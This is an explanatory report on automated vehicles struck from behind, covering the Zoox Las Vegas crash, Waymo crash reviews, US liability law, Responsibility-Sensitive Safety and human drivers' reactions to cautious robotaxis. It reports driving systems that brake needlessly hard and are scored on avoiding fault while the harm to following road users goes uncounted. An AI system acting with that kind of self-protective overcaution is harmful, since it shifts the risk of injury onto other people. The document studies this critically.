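# When an AI system's cautious behaviour raises the risk for the people around it: automated vehicles struck from behind and how to count the harm

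## What it means for safe behaviour to raise other people's risk

An automated driving system is hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set conditions. Its best-known use is the robotaxi, a taxi with nobody at the wheel. These systems avoid many collisions by braking early, braking hard or stopping, and the people around them have to react. A driver behind who does not expect the braking may hit the vehicle. That driver is usually legally at fault, so a developer who counts only the collisions its system causes may see nothing wrong, even if the system has made the road more dangerous for other people.

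The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. After an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, one company recalled its software because the braking put people behind the vehicle at risk. But other drivers seem to run into vehicles in Waymo's driverless fleet, the largest, less often than they run into human-driven cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports a rate 40% lower per mile.

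### One crash, three verdicts

On 24 April 2024, a Toyota Highlander belonging to Zoox, a robotaxi developer owned by Amazon, was driving itself through Las Vegas with a safety driver on board. It braked for a cyclist, and a motorcyclist behind it, who was accelerating in an apparent attempt to overtake, ran into its rear. The crash caused minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024). In a chronology later sent to NHTSA, Zoox (2025) wrote that its software had "braked unnecessarily hard for an adjacent bicyclist". Claims Journal (2025), an insurance trade publication, reported that Zoox had identified the trigger as a traffic light that had just turned green and a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk.

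This crash can reasonably be judged in three ways. The software did its job in that the vehicle didn't hit the cyclist. The motorcyclist was probably at fault under the ordinary rule that drivers must leave themselves room to stop, although neither Zoox nor NHTSA assigned legal blame in describing the crash. And someone was hurt, when gentler braking might have prevented the injury without harming the cyclist. All three judgments can be true at once, so it helps to have separate words for them.

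Behaviour is locally safe if it lowers the harm counted in a system's own score, usually harm that the system causes directly or gets blamed for. The score could be, for example, a penalty inside the planning software or the collision count that managers review before a launch. The Las Vegas braking was locally safe if the score counted harm to the cyclist but not to the motorcyclist.

The harm to the motorcyclist is an interaction externality, meaning expected harm to other people that arises from how they respond to a system and that the system's own score leaves out. Economists use "externality" for a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker and so gives the decision-maker no reason to avoid it. For example, a factory's smoke may dirty the neighbours' washing. The owner may bear the neighbours no ill will, but doesn't pay their laundry bills, so the factory makes more smoke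 than it would if the owner had to pay. On the road, the harm comes about through another person's reaction, which makes it easy to blame that person for all of it.

The risk to other road users can change whether braking is the safer choice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a cyclist will swerve into the vehicle's path, and that braking hard would prevent the resulting injury. Suppose also that braking hard creates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a motorcyclist behind will hit the vehicle and suffer an equally bad injury. Braking would then cause ten expected injuries for each one it prevents, but software that counts only the risk to the cyclist would still brake.

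More generally, let p be the chance of a collision ahead that braking would prevent, and H the harm that collision would do. Let q be the added chance of a crash from behind, and F its harm to other people. Let c stand for the costs of braking that the score does include, such as discomfort to passengers. The system brakes when

pH > c

whereas a decision that counted everyone would require

pH > c + qF.

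The interaction externality, qF, leads to the wrong decision only when pH falls between c and c + qF. If the cyclist in the example had a 1 in 10 chance of swerving, braking would be right under either rule.

In practice the externality is rarely total, because a crash from behind also affects the developer. It damages the automated vehicle, shakes up anyone inside it, and may lead to an investigation of the company. These consequences often reach the developer late and only in part.

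### Fault and contribution

Fault is blame for a crash under law or a formal rule. Contribution is causal, and a system contributed to a crash if behaving differently would have prevented it or made it less severe. The different behaviour has to be something the vehicle could sensibly have done at the time. Otherwise every vehicle would contribute to every crash it is in, since staying off the road would have prevented its involvement.

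A system can contribute to a crash without being at fault. In Palo Alto in December 2025, a Waymo turning right stopped inside a crosswalk to yield to an approaching cyclist. The cyclist entered the crosswalk against a red light, hit the side of the vehicle, fell, and went to hospital with minor injuries. The case comes from Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a review of 78 driverless Waymo crashes serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag. The cyclist was in the wrong for entering on red, but the reviewers thought the collision might not have happened if the Waymo had kept moving, in which case its stop contributed to the crash.

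A system can also be at fault without contributing to a crash. At least one Waymo was stopped in a no-stopping zone when another vehicle hit it. If stopping there broke a rule, the system was at fault to that extent. Whether the breach contributed to the crash depends on how the other driver came to hit the Waymo. A driver drifting along the kerb might have hit it even in a lawful space a few metres further on, in which case the breach contributed nothing. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor whom Understanding AI consulted, suggested asking "would a taxi stop here?" rather than looking only at whether the spot was legal.

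An externality can arise even when nothing touches the automated vehicle, and a count of collisions with that vehicle would miss it. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. The Waymo made a fallback stop, which is a stop in or beside the road when a vehicle cannot continue. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles went around it. Then an SUV steering around the Waymo collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain.

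### What does not count

An ordinary malfunction raises the risk of crashes that the developer is already trying to prevent. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a Zoox fault that, at speeds above 40 mph, could produce overconfident predictions of what a vehicle emerging from a driveway would do, leaving the Zoox unable to avoid a collision. Any sensible safety score would count that added risk, and the developer has strong reason to fix the fault.

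The two are not always easy to separate. The Las Vegas braking also involved a mistake, and the freeway stop began with a routing error. The harm is external because it falls on other people. Software without a bug could brake in the same way if its designers had told it to consider the risk to the cyclist and ignore the risk to everyone behind.

A justified emergency stop can also end in a struck-from-behind crash, meaning one in which another road user hits the rear of the vehicle under study. In a collision report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, Zoox (2025) described a cyclist on an electric bike who veered left across the path of an empty Zoox in San Francisco. The vehicle braked hard, but the two still made contact. No one hit the Zoox from behind. If a motorcyclist had, a table of crash types would show the event the same way as the one in Las Vegas. But the danger ahead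 was real, and counting the motorcyclist's risk would probably not have changed the decision to brake.

For this reason, a raw count of struck-from-behind crashes proves little. In 48 of the 78 Waymo crashes that Understanding AI examined, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 of those, the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light, and in another six it was yielding to a pedestrian or vehicle. A careful human would have stopped in most of those places too. A few cases look different, such as one in which a Waymo stopped after detecting a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed.

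Hard braking means deceleration above a set threshold, whether or not the situation called for it. When NHTSA investigated Zoox, it asked for every braking event above 0.4 g, about 3.9 metres per second squared. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024) describes a narrower concern about sudden braking for road users who were not ahead of the vehicle, and the danger to people behind who could not reasonably anticipate it. That danger depends largely on the following driver, the person driving or riding directly behind, and on their time headway, which is the time they need to cover the gap at their current speed. Someone travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres back, has a headway of two seconds.

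### Who operates driverless vehicles

In the United States, driverless operation mostly means Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In September 2026 it offered public service in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

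Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from state data that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone in the third quarter of 2026, nearly double the figure of a year earlier. Nearly half of those miles had no rider aboard, and an empty robotaxi that crashes can hurt only people outside it.

Other American fleets are much smaller. Zoox's July 2026 recall covered 105 driverless robotaxis whose software might miss heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Tesla runs a service in Austin, and May Mobility operates in several small cities. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go had announced more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Nearly everything known about crash rates therefore comes from Waymo, and a good record there is not evidence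 that other companies' software is safe.

### Why roads are a good place to look

Few automated systems have their harm to outsiders recorded as thoroughly as these. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving driving automation under its Standing General Order. The version now in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies when the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash. A vehicle counts as involved, even without contact, if its braking, steering or other performance contributed, or allegedly contributed, to someone else's impact, so the pickup truck on US 101 counts. Companies must report within five days if a crash kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow or involves a strike on a vulnerable road user. Vulnerable road users are people not in a motor vehicle with more than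 three wheels, including pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

Companies no longer have to report many of the minor crashes in which an automated vehicle is struck from behind, though they must still report the most serious ones. Since June 2025, a crash with expected damage of $1,000 or less has been exempt if another vehicle hit the company's vehicle and none of the more serious criteria apply. NHTSA explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it wanted to filter out many incidents in which someone hits a stationary automated vehicle. It accepted in the same notice that a stationary vehicle can contribute to a crash, but kept the rule.

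Crash reports alone give only counts, which can mislead. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page warns that a company with more crashes may simply run more vehicles over many more miles, and the agency does not collect mileage under the order. Waymo publishes its own mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate and compare it with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. The rate ratio is the system's rate divided by the benchmark, and a ratio below 1 means the system has fewer crashes per mile. The 40% reduction that Teoh and colleagues found is a rate ratio of 0.6.

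Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the districts where its vehicles drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% that are not reported to police. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. This is reasonable because police records do not list untouched vehicles either, so the human benchmark has no equivalent count. But the comparison then misses crashes like the one on US 101, in which an externality is easiest to see.

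### The questions in order

Anyone judging such a system should first ask whether the harm is real, meaning that people are being hurt in a pattern and not just in one or two memorable crashes. They should then ask whether the system contributed to the harm, whoever was at fault. Next, they should compare the size of the harm with the harm the same caution prevents, and only then ask what should change.

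In *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), NHTSA investigators concluded that the company's vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. Zoox disputed the size of the risk, arguing that the injuries were minor and the situations too rare to amount to a defect, before it agreed to file a recall for software it had already updated. A developer that softens the braking after a bad crash without first assessing the size of the risk may spare the next motorcyclist but hit the next cyclist who actually swerves.

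## How law and design rules reward a system for avoiding fault

Whether a developer has reason to worry about the driver behind depends partly on who pays after a crash. In most US states, courts presume that a driver who ran into the back of another vehicle was negligent. The presumption follows from the duty to leave enough room. California's Vehicle Code, for example, forbids drivers to follow another vehicle more closely than is reasonable and prudent for the speed, traffic and road conditions. The person behind will probably lose without a good enough explanation, even if the person in front doesn't prove carelessness.

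A sudden, needless stop by the vehicle in front can rebut the presumption that the following driver was negligent, but courts don't accept this explanation readily. In *Clampitt v. D.J. Spencer Sales* (2001), the Florida Supreme Court held that an abrupt stop doesn't rebut the presumption if the following driver could reasonably have expected it at that time and place. In *Birge v. Charron* (2012), where a motorcycle had run into the back of a car, the same court held that a jury may divide the blame once there is evidence that the front driver was also negligent. Front drivers have duties too. California forbids them to slow suddenly without signalling to the vehicle immediately behind, if they have the opportunity to signal. It also forbids them to stop in a way that blocks normal traffic, unless safety or the law requires the stop.

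Dividing the blame can make the developer pay for part of the harm. Suppose a motorcyclist hits a robotaxi from behind and loses $100,000, and a jury puts 70% of the blame on the rider and 30% on the developer. In California, which has divided damages by share of blame since *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), the developer would owe $30,000. In Nevada, where the Zoox and the motorcycle collided, it would owe nothing, because state law denies damages to anyone more to blame than the people they are suing. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, a claimant who was even slightly negligent usually gets nothing.

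In the earlier notation, qF is the expected harm to other people from a crash behind. If the developer pays a share s of it, its expected cost is qsF and other people bear the remaining q(1 − s)F. The presumption against rear drivers keeps s small, and a rule like Nevada's can make it zero. So liability law gives the developer much less reason to protect the following driver than to avoid hitting a cyclist.

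### Turning fault into mathematics

Courts assign blame one crash at a time, long after the software has acted. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) tried to set the rules for blame in advance. All three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and automated driving technology. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical driving rules meant to ensure that the vehicle never causes an accident. They presented it as formalizing the duty of care, the tort law principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

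They started from the fact that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from steering into it, and it can be sure of avoiding that position only by staying off the road. They also doubted that test driving could establish safety. They wanted no more than one fatal accident in a billion hours, a rate a thousand times lower than the one they assumed for human drivers. Checking that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

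The designers of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) looked for something that a developer could prove about the car's own conduct. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) describes RSS as meant to prevent only those accidents for which the car would be blamed.

RSS begins with five rules that most drivers would recognise: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, treat right of way as given by others, not taken, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

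To make the rule about the car in front exact, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate how much room the rear car needs in the worst case it has to prepare for. In that case, the front car brakes as hard as it reasonably could, while the rear car speeds up until its driver reacts and then brakes only moderately. The safe distance d is

d = uρ + ½aρ² + (u + aρ)²/2b − v²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here u is the rear car's speed and v is the front car's speed. The response time, ρ, is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at B at most. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the distance that the front car covers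 while stopping.

The result depends heavily on the values chosen. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives an example with a response time of 0.3 seconds, where a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. If both cars travel at 15 metres per second, or about 34 mph, the rear car needs a gap of 21 metres. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, which is more like a human driver's, it needs 51 metres, a time headway of 3.4 seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that motorway drivers commonly keep much less than 1.5 seconds. They want regulators to help set the values, so regulators would in effect decide how many of today's drivers are in breach.

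Two cars are in a dangerous situation when the gap between them is shorter than the safe distance and, on a road with several lanes, they are also too close sideways. The rear car's proper response is to accelerate at no more than a during the response time, then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Under RSS, a car is responsible for a collision if it failed to make its proper response.

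The proof starts at a moment when the gap is safe. The cars can't collide while it stays safe. If it becomes unsafe, the rear car makes its proper response, and the formula guarantees that it will either regain a safe gap or stop without hitting the car ahead. The same argument then applies from that moment. A car that follows the rule will therefore never run into the car ahead, as long as the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than B.

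### Two cars and one verdict

Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 15 metres apart, which is a time headway of one second. The front car starts to brake. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

If the front car also brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it has slowed to 6 metres per second by the time the follower starts braking, while the follower is still doing 15. Both cars then slow at the same rate, so the follower keeps closing at 9 metres per second, about 20 mph, and hits the front car roughly 2.4 seconds after the front car began to brake.

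If the front car brakes at 3 instead, nobody gets hurt. The gap shrinks to 8.25 metres, when the two cars reach the same speed, and then grows. But the front car now takes 37.5 metres to stop, twice the 18.75 metres it needed before. It could also brake at a rate in between.

| Front car's braking | Front car's stopping distance | What happens behind |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 18.75 m | Collision at a closing speed of 9 m/s |
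| 4.2 m/s² | 26.8 m | Follower stops about half a metre short |
| 3 m/s² | 37.5 m | Gap never falls below 8.25 m |

How hard the front car should brake depends on how far away the obstacle is. If a child is standing 20 metres ahead, the car has to brake at 6 m/s² and accept being hit from behind. If the obstacle is 30 metres ahead, braking at 4.2 m/s² protects everyone.

Under RSS, the follower is in breach in all three cases before the front car brakes. If both braking limits are 6 metres per second squared and the follower does not accelerate during its response time, the two braking distances cancel out. The safe distance is then the 22.5 metres that the follower covers before reacting, and the follower is 7.5 metres too close.

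### What the front car owes

Under the basic proper response, the front car's only duty is not to brake harder than B while the gap is unsafe. It makes no difference whether there was anything to brake for or how close the follower was. With B set at 6, the front car complies in every row of the table.

The fifth rule, about avoiding accidents where possible, adds another duty. When one car has failed to respond properly, the other must escape the danger if it can do so without breaking the basic rules towards anyone else. The definition doesn't limit this duty to rear cars, so, read literally, it can also apply to a front car that is being tailgated. A robotaxi that braked hard for no reason on an otherwise empty road could then share responsibility for the crash if a car close behind hit it.

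This gives the follower only limited help because of what counts as an escape under RSS. The test assumes that the other car will carry on as it is, so until the follower in the example reacts, the test assumes it will never slow down. On that assumption, braking at 3 is no more of an escape than braking at 6, because both bring the cars closer together. Only speeding up or moving aside would count. If the front car can do neither, perhaps because there is a queue ahead and traffic alongside, the duty lapses and the front car may brake as hard as B allows. So RSS can sometimes forbid needless braking, but it doesn't require the front car to choose the gentler of two ways to stop.

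Researchers who formalised RSS in logic have tended to leave out the duty to escape. Roohi and colleagues formalised only the most basic rules, and their only requirement for the front car is a limit on how hard it may brake. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, set aside the fifth rule because they found it too vague. The omission is understandable, but it removes the main protection RSS gives a driver who follows too closely.

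Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain why they didn't require more of the front car. They consider a rule that would make it speed up a little when another vehicle approaches fast from behind. If the next car ahead is braking at the same time, the front car would have to speed up for one neighbour and slow down for the other. RSS avoids such contradictions by working out the car's duty to each neighbour separately and then obeying the strictest limit on acceleration. With the extra rule, the software would have to consider all the vehicles together. That takes more computing and, they write, "requires a different proof technique", though they don't say that such a proof is impossible.

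This is a good reason not to give a duty to speed up the same rank as the duty not to hit the car ahead. It is a weaker reason to reject a lower-ranked duty, such as braking no harder than necessary when someone is close behind, because that duty would not apply when it conflicted with stopping in time. The duty to escape already works like this. Leaving the follower out of the basic rules therefore looks like a choice made partly for the sake of the proof. It may still have been sensible in 2017, since a regulator can do little with a rule that nobody can check.

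### Accidents between other people

Considering one neighbour at a time also makes it hard to see harm that spreads from car to car. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a driver who brakes repeatedly, making the car behind do the same, until a third car runs into the second. They argue that the first car, which hasn't touched another, isn't responsible for the accident under RSS, even though everyday experience suggests that its driver helped to cause it.

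They make the objection precise with deontic logic, a family of logics for reasoning about obligations. In the version they use, not refraining from something you could have refrained from is equivalent to doing it. They read RSS as allowing a car not to refrain from facilitating an accident between two other cars, so it follows that RSS allows the car to facilitate the accident. The inference is valid, but it fits the braking example imperfectly. In this logic, an agent brings something about only if its action guarantees the result, whereas repeated braking only makes a pile-up more likely.

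Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a similar gap in their own rules. A car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The car following it, whose view was blocked, can't swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. The following car isn't responsible, because RSS allowed it to assume that the car ahead was keeping a proper distance from whatever was in front. The car that swerved broke the rules but wasn't in the collision, and the researchers say it is unclear whether it can be blamed. The Waymo that stopped on US 101 wasn't hit either when two other vehicles collided, so a definition of responsibility that covers only the colliding vehicles would exclude it.

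### What RSS gets right

The Mobileye researchers considered the harm that timid driving can do. One of their goals was a rule that allows agile driving, because an over-defensive car would "inevitably" confuse human drivers and block traffic. In their view, a careful car can still affect other drivers. If it changed lanes only when the gap was so large that no one had to adjust, it would hold everyone up.

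They also treat braking for nothing as a safety problem. A sensing system can miss a real danger or report one that doesn't exist, which they call a ghost. A ghost may be dangerous if the car is moving fast, brakes hard and has someone behind it. They propose building three sensing subsystems on different technologies and following the majority, so that one faulty subsystem can't trigger the brakes by itself. If each subsystem's probability of missing a danger and its probability of reporting a ghost are both at most p, the chance that the combined system makes either mistake is no more than 6cp². The factor c is 1 if the subsystems' errors are independent and larger if they tend to occur together. With c at 1 and p at one in 100,000 per hour, the combined chance is below one in a billion.

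A majority vote can help with hazards that don't exist, but it would probably not have helped in Las Vegas, where the software braked too hard for a real cyclist.

The paper's most impressive result is a proof that no collisions would occur if all road users made their proper responses, even where they can't see each other. It shows that the rules are consistent, and a regulator could reasonably want every automated vehicle to follow them. But the proof doesn't apply to the road as a whole while people drive too close to the car in front, as the follower in the example does. Under those conditions, the rules guarantee only that the automated vehicle won't run into others from behind, not that others won't run into it.

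Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) raise a related difficulty in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*. They class RSS as a behavioural contract, in which each participant promises to behave in a certain way as long as the others do too. Designers have to settle such a contract before the participants start to interact, so it suits a new fleet of robots better than human drivers, who were already on the road and never agreed to it.

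### From RSS to IEEE 2846

Part of the appeal of RSS to manufacturers is that it would limit their liability. Hasuo concludes that a vehicle isn't responsible for an accident as long as it follows the RSS principles, and describes this as an answer to a major obstacle to deployment, the risk of unexpected and excessive claims against manufacturers. For this reason, people have promoted RSS in several standards efforts. Hasuo singles out the work on IEEE 2846, a standard the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in April 2022.

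The standard is much more modest than RSS. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions a developer must make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. A developer might have to assume, for instance, that a car ahead could brake at up to some maximum rate. According to the *WG* page that the standard's working group maintains at IEEE, the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee that the overall system is safe. It therefore wouldn't cover a false detection that makes a vehicle brake for nothing.

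One scenario does include the driver behind. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) describes a vehicle travelling between a leading and a trailing road user. The developer has to assume a maximum acceleration and a minimum braking rate for the trailing road user. But a developer could still assume that followers will brake hard enough, and design a vehicle that relies on this.

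Certad and colleagues also measured real driving, using almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. In 328 cases of a car driving behind another vehicle, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was about 2 metres per second squared. One campus can't represent all roads, and emergencies are rare enough that three hours of video may contain none. Even so, the front car in the example brakes at 6 metres per second squared, about three times as hard as any front vehicle in those 328 cases.

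The standard doesn't specify how the automated vehicle should behave, and Li and colleagues note that it includes no procedure for testing whether a vehicle conforms. They add that two conforming vehicles might still be unsafe together. They compare this to points on a plane that count as safe together if they are within a set distance of each other. Two points can each be within that distance of a reference point but lie on opposite sides of it, too far from each other. Likewise, vehicles from two companies may not be safe together even if each passes a test against the same standard partner.

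According to IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the group has published an amendment to the standard, IEEE 2846a, that covers more scenarios and road users. A separate guide to applying the standard, IEEE 3321, came out in April 2025. Eight companies had votes in the group in May 2026, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber but not Mobileye.

### Why a fault-only score leaves the follower out

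The problem doesn't depend on the details of RSS or of American law. Suppose that each action open to a system has three costs. Let C be the cost in delay and discomfort, let A be the expected harm from crashes for which the system is at fault, and let N be the expected harm from crashes for which someone else is at fault. A system that is penalised only for at-fault crashes chooses the action with the lowest

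C + A

whereas the full cost to everyone is

C + A + N.

The system gives two actions the same score if they have the same C and the same A, however much they differ in N. If the front car in the example has plenty of room ahead and comfort is ignored, braking at 6 and braking at 3 score equally, even though one of them leads to a 20 mph collision.

In practice A will rarely be exactly equal, which can make matters worse. Braking at 6 stops the car in half the distance, which might reduce the chance of an at-fault collision by one in a billion. The system would then brake at 6, even if it predicted with certainty that the follower would crash.

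Passengers, however, dislike hard braking, so a system that counts their discomfort will brake more gently, which incidentally protects the driver behind. This protection could disappear when a robotaxi drives empty, as Waymo's often do, if the developer counts comfort only when passengers are aboard.

A planner can also neglect the follower because of how it makes predictions, whatever its score. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Naumann, Lauer and Stiller, 2018) explains that many planners first predict where everyone else will go and then steer around them like obstacles. Such a planner assumes that its movements have no effect on anyone else's. If it predicts that the car behind will hold its speed, any stop appears to end in a collision, so a designer has a reason to leave followers out of the calculation. Shalev-Shwartz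 and colleagues do allow for some reactions in their planner. For example, they assume that after a safe cut-in, the car behind will slow down enough not to hit them, which is usually true but fails in a struck-from-behind crash.

None of this is evidence that any company optimises its software in this way. RSS only limits the commands that the planning software may issue, and within those limits a developer can give weight to anything, including the risk to people behind. Hasuo describes a safety metric based on RSS, which rates a vehicle's path by how wide a margin it satisfies the rules. A company that tuned its software to that metric alone would come close to the fault-only case, but Hasuo doesn't report that any company has.

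Companies also bear part of the cost of crashes that are not their fault, and NHTSA can seek a recall without showing that the company was legally to blame. One would expect the braking in Las Vegas from software that ignored the motorcyclist, but also from software that took the motorcyclist into account and badly overestimated the danger to the cyclist.

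## Why human drivers misjudge cautious vehicles and how they adapt to them

The traffic light had just turned green when the Zoox braked in Las Vegas, so the motorcyclist behind it had good reason to expect it to drive on. As well as watching the brake lights of the vehicle ahead, drivers look past it to the signal, the queue or the pedestrian at the kerb, and predict what it will do next. They react later when it brakes for something they can't see, or that wouldn't make a person brake, than when it brakes for something they have also seen.

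In 2000, the psychologist Marc Green reviewed the research on braking times and concluded that expectation made the largest difference. Drivers who knew when and where they would have to brake reached the pedal in about 0.7 to 0.75 seconds. They took about 1.25 seconds to respond to a common but unexpected signal, such as brake lights ahead, and about 1.5 seconds when something entered the road by surprise. At 15 metres per second, a car travels at least 11 metres further during the slowest response than during the quickest. Drivers probably take between 1.25 and 1.5 seconds to respond to unexplained braking. The driver behind sees brake lights, but they don't show how hard the vehicle is braking, and with no hazard in sight the driver may assume that it is only slowing a little.

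As in the earlier two-car example, a driver who follows at the same speed as the vehicle ahead and brakes equally hard has to react within the time headway to avoid hitting it. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports a mean headway of 1.42 seconds on highways, with extremes of 0.44 seconds on highways and 0.80 seconds on local roads. At the mean highway headway, a driver who brakes equally hard would avoid a collision with a reaction time of 1.25 seconds, but not with one of 1.5 seconds.

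Such gaps usually don't lead to a crash because the vehicle ahead seldom brakes hard. If it slows gently, a follower who reacts late can compensate by braking harder. People also adjust the gap to the kind of vehicle in front. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) reports a simulator experiment in which drivers spent 28.3% of their time behind cars at gaps below 1.5 seconds, but only 13.2% of their time behind trucks. A gap that is long enough for the braking a driver expects may be too short if the vehicle ahead brakes differently.

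Jin (2025), in *The Missing Link in Automated Vehicle Safety*, writes that if an automated vehicle brakes much earlier or later than a human would at a junction, drivers may end up in a "dilemma zone", where they can neither stop safely nor carry on through.

How a car brakes may matter even when the reason for braking is obvious. In *Preventing Crashes in Mixed Traffic with Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Sharma, Talebpour and colleagues (2020) had 48 people follow a lead car through eight simulated junctions with stop signs. For half the participants, the lead car slowed at a constant rate of between 1 and 3.25 metres per second squared, to represent an automated vehicle. For the other half, it copied the speeds of four experienced human drivers. Participants behind the automated-style car braked late in all but the gentlest stops.

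The statistical evidence is weak, though. Participants' braking differed from the automated-style car's overall, but not when the researchers tested each of the car's four braking rates separately. They also compared each group only with the car it was following, not with the other group. Every stop was at a stop sign, so the experiment provides little evidence about stops with no visible cause.

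### Waymo and Lyft at all-way stops

*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Xu and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of misjudgement in real traffic. The study used about 570 hours of recordings that Waymo had released from its automated vehicles in six cities, and more than 1,000 hours that the ride-hailing company Lyft had released from its own in Palo Alto. It focused on junctions with a stop sign on every approach, where drivers have to work out among themselves who goes first.

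They found about 2,600 conflicts, counting any encounter in which two vehicles' paths crossed or merged less than ten seconds apart and at least one vehicle changed speed by more than 3 metres per second. Many of these encounters must have been uneventful.

For each conflict, the researchers calculated three measures of how close it came to a collision. Post-encroachment time is the time between the first vehicle leaving the point where the paths meet and the second arriving there. Time to collision is how long the vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed or course, and the researchers recorded its lowest value. Required deceleration is how hard the second vehicle would have to brake to stop before the meeting point. For a vehicle travelling at speed v at a distance x from that point, it is

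v²/2x

and the researchers took the highest value during the approach. A car doing 6 metres per second, 20 metres away, would need to brake at 0.9 metres per second squared. The second vehicle came from a different approach, so it was not a following driver in the usual sense.

The averages for crossing paths were as follows.

| Measure | Human goes after human | Human goes after automated vehicle | Automated vehicle goes after human |
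|---|---|---|---|
| Post-encroachment time, Waymo data | 4.08 s | 3.83 s | 5.33 s |
| Post-encroachment time, Lyft data | 4.68 s | 3.85 s | 7.35 s |
| Lowest time to collision, Waymo data | 5.08 s | 4.53 s | 5.37 s |
| Lowest time to collision, Lyft data | 4.71 s | 3.85 s | 4.81 s |
| Required deceleration, Waymo data | 0.53 m/s² | 0.69 m/s² | 0.39 m/s² |
| Required deceleration, Lyft data | 0.61 m/s² | 0.88 m/s² | 0.65 m/s² |

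When automated vehicles went second, they left more time than people did. But people tended to leave less time and needed to brake harder when they went after an automated vehicle than when they went after another human. Of these differences, only the one between 4.08 and 3.83 seconds in the Waymo data could plausibly be due to chance. The pattern was the same where paths merged, with required deceleration rising from 0.58 to 0.89 in the Waymo data and from 0.59 to 0.85 in Lyft's.

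Rahmani and colleagues describe a paradox in which automated vehicles keep larger safety margins, yet their caution can create situations that human drivers don't expect. They suggest that drivers hesitated and braked late because they couldn't tell whether the automated vehicle was yielding or going.

That explanation is plausible, but it goes beyond the data. The recordings contain no crashes and no information about what drivers expected, so both the danger and the surprise are inferences. A driver who trusted the automated vehicle to clear the junction promptly would also approach it faster and produce the same figures. The braking was also mild, with every average below 0.9 metres per second squared, while Sharma and colleagues cite 2 as a comfortable rate. However, an average can hide the few dangerous encounters that lead to crashes.

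People also behaved more consistently around automated vehicles. In Lyft's crossing data, the standard deviation of post-encroachment time was 2.18 seconds when a human crossed after a human and 1.28 seconds when a human crossed after an automated vehicle. Rahmani and colleagues think automated vehicles might make traffic more uniform. That could make people easier to predict, but it isn't necessarily safer, because the average gap was also shorter and fewer drivers were probably leaving long ones.

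The researchers estimated, moment by moment, which vehicle would reach the meeting point first if neither changed speed. People who went ahead of a Lyft vehicle had often been on course to arrive second, and the researchers suspect they were taking advantage of its timid driving. They found much less of this with Waymos, which drove more like people. But the data look the same whether a driver forced the automated vehicle to yield or went first because it had already slowed to let them through.

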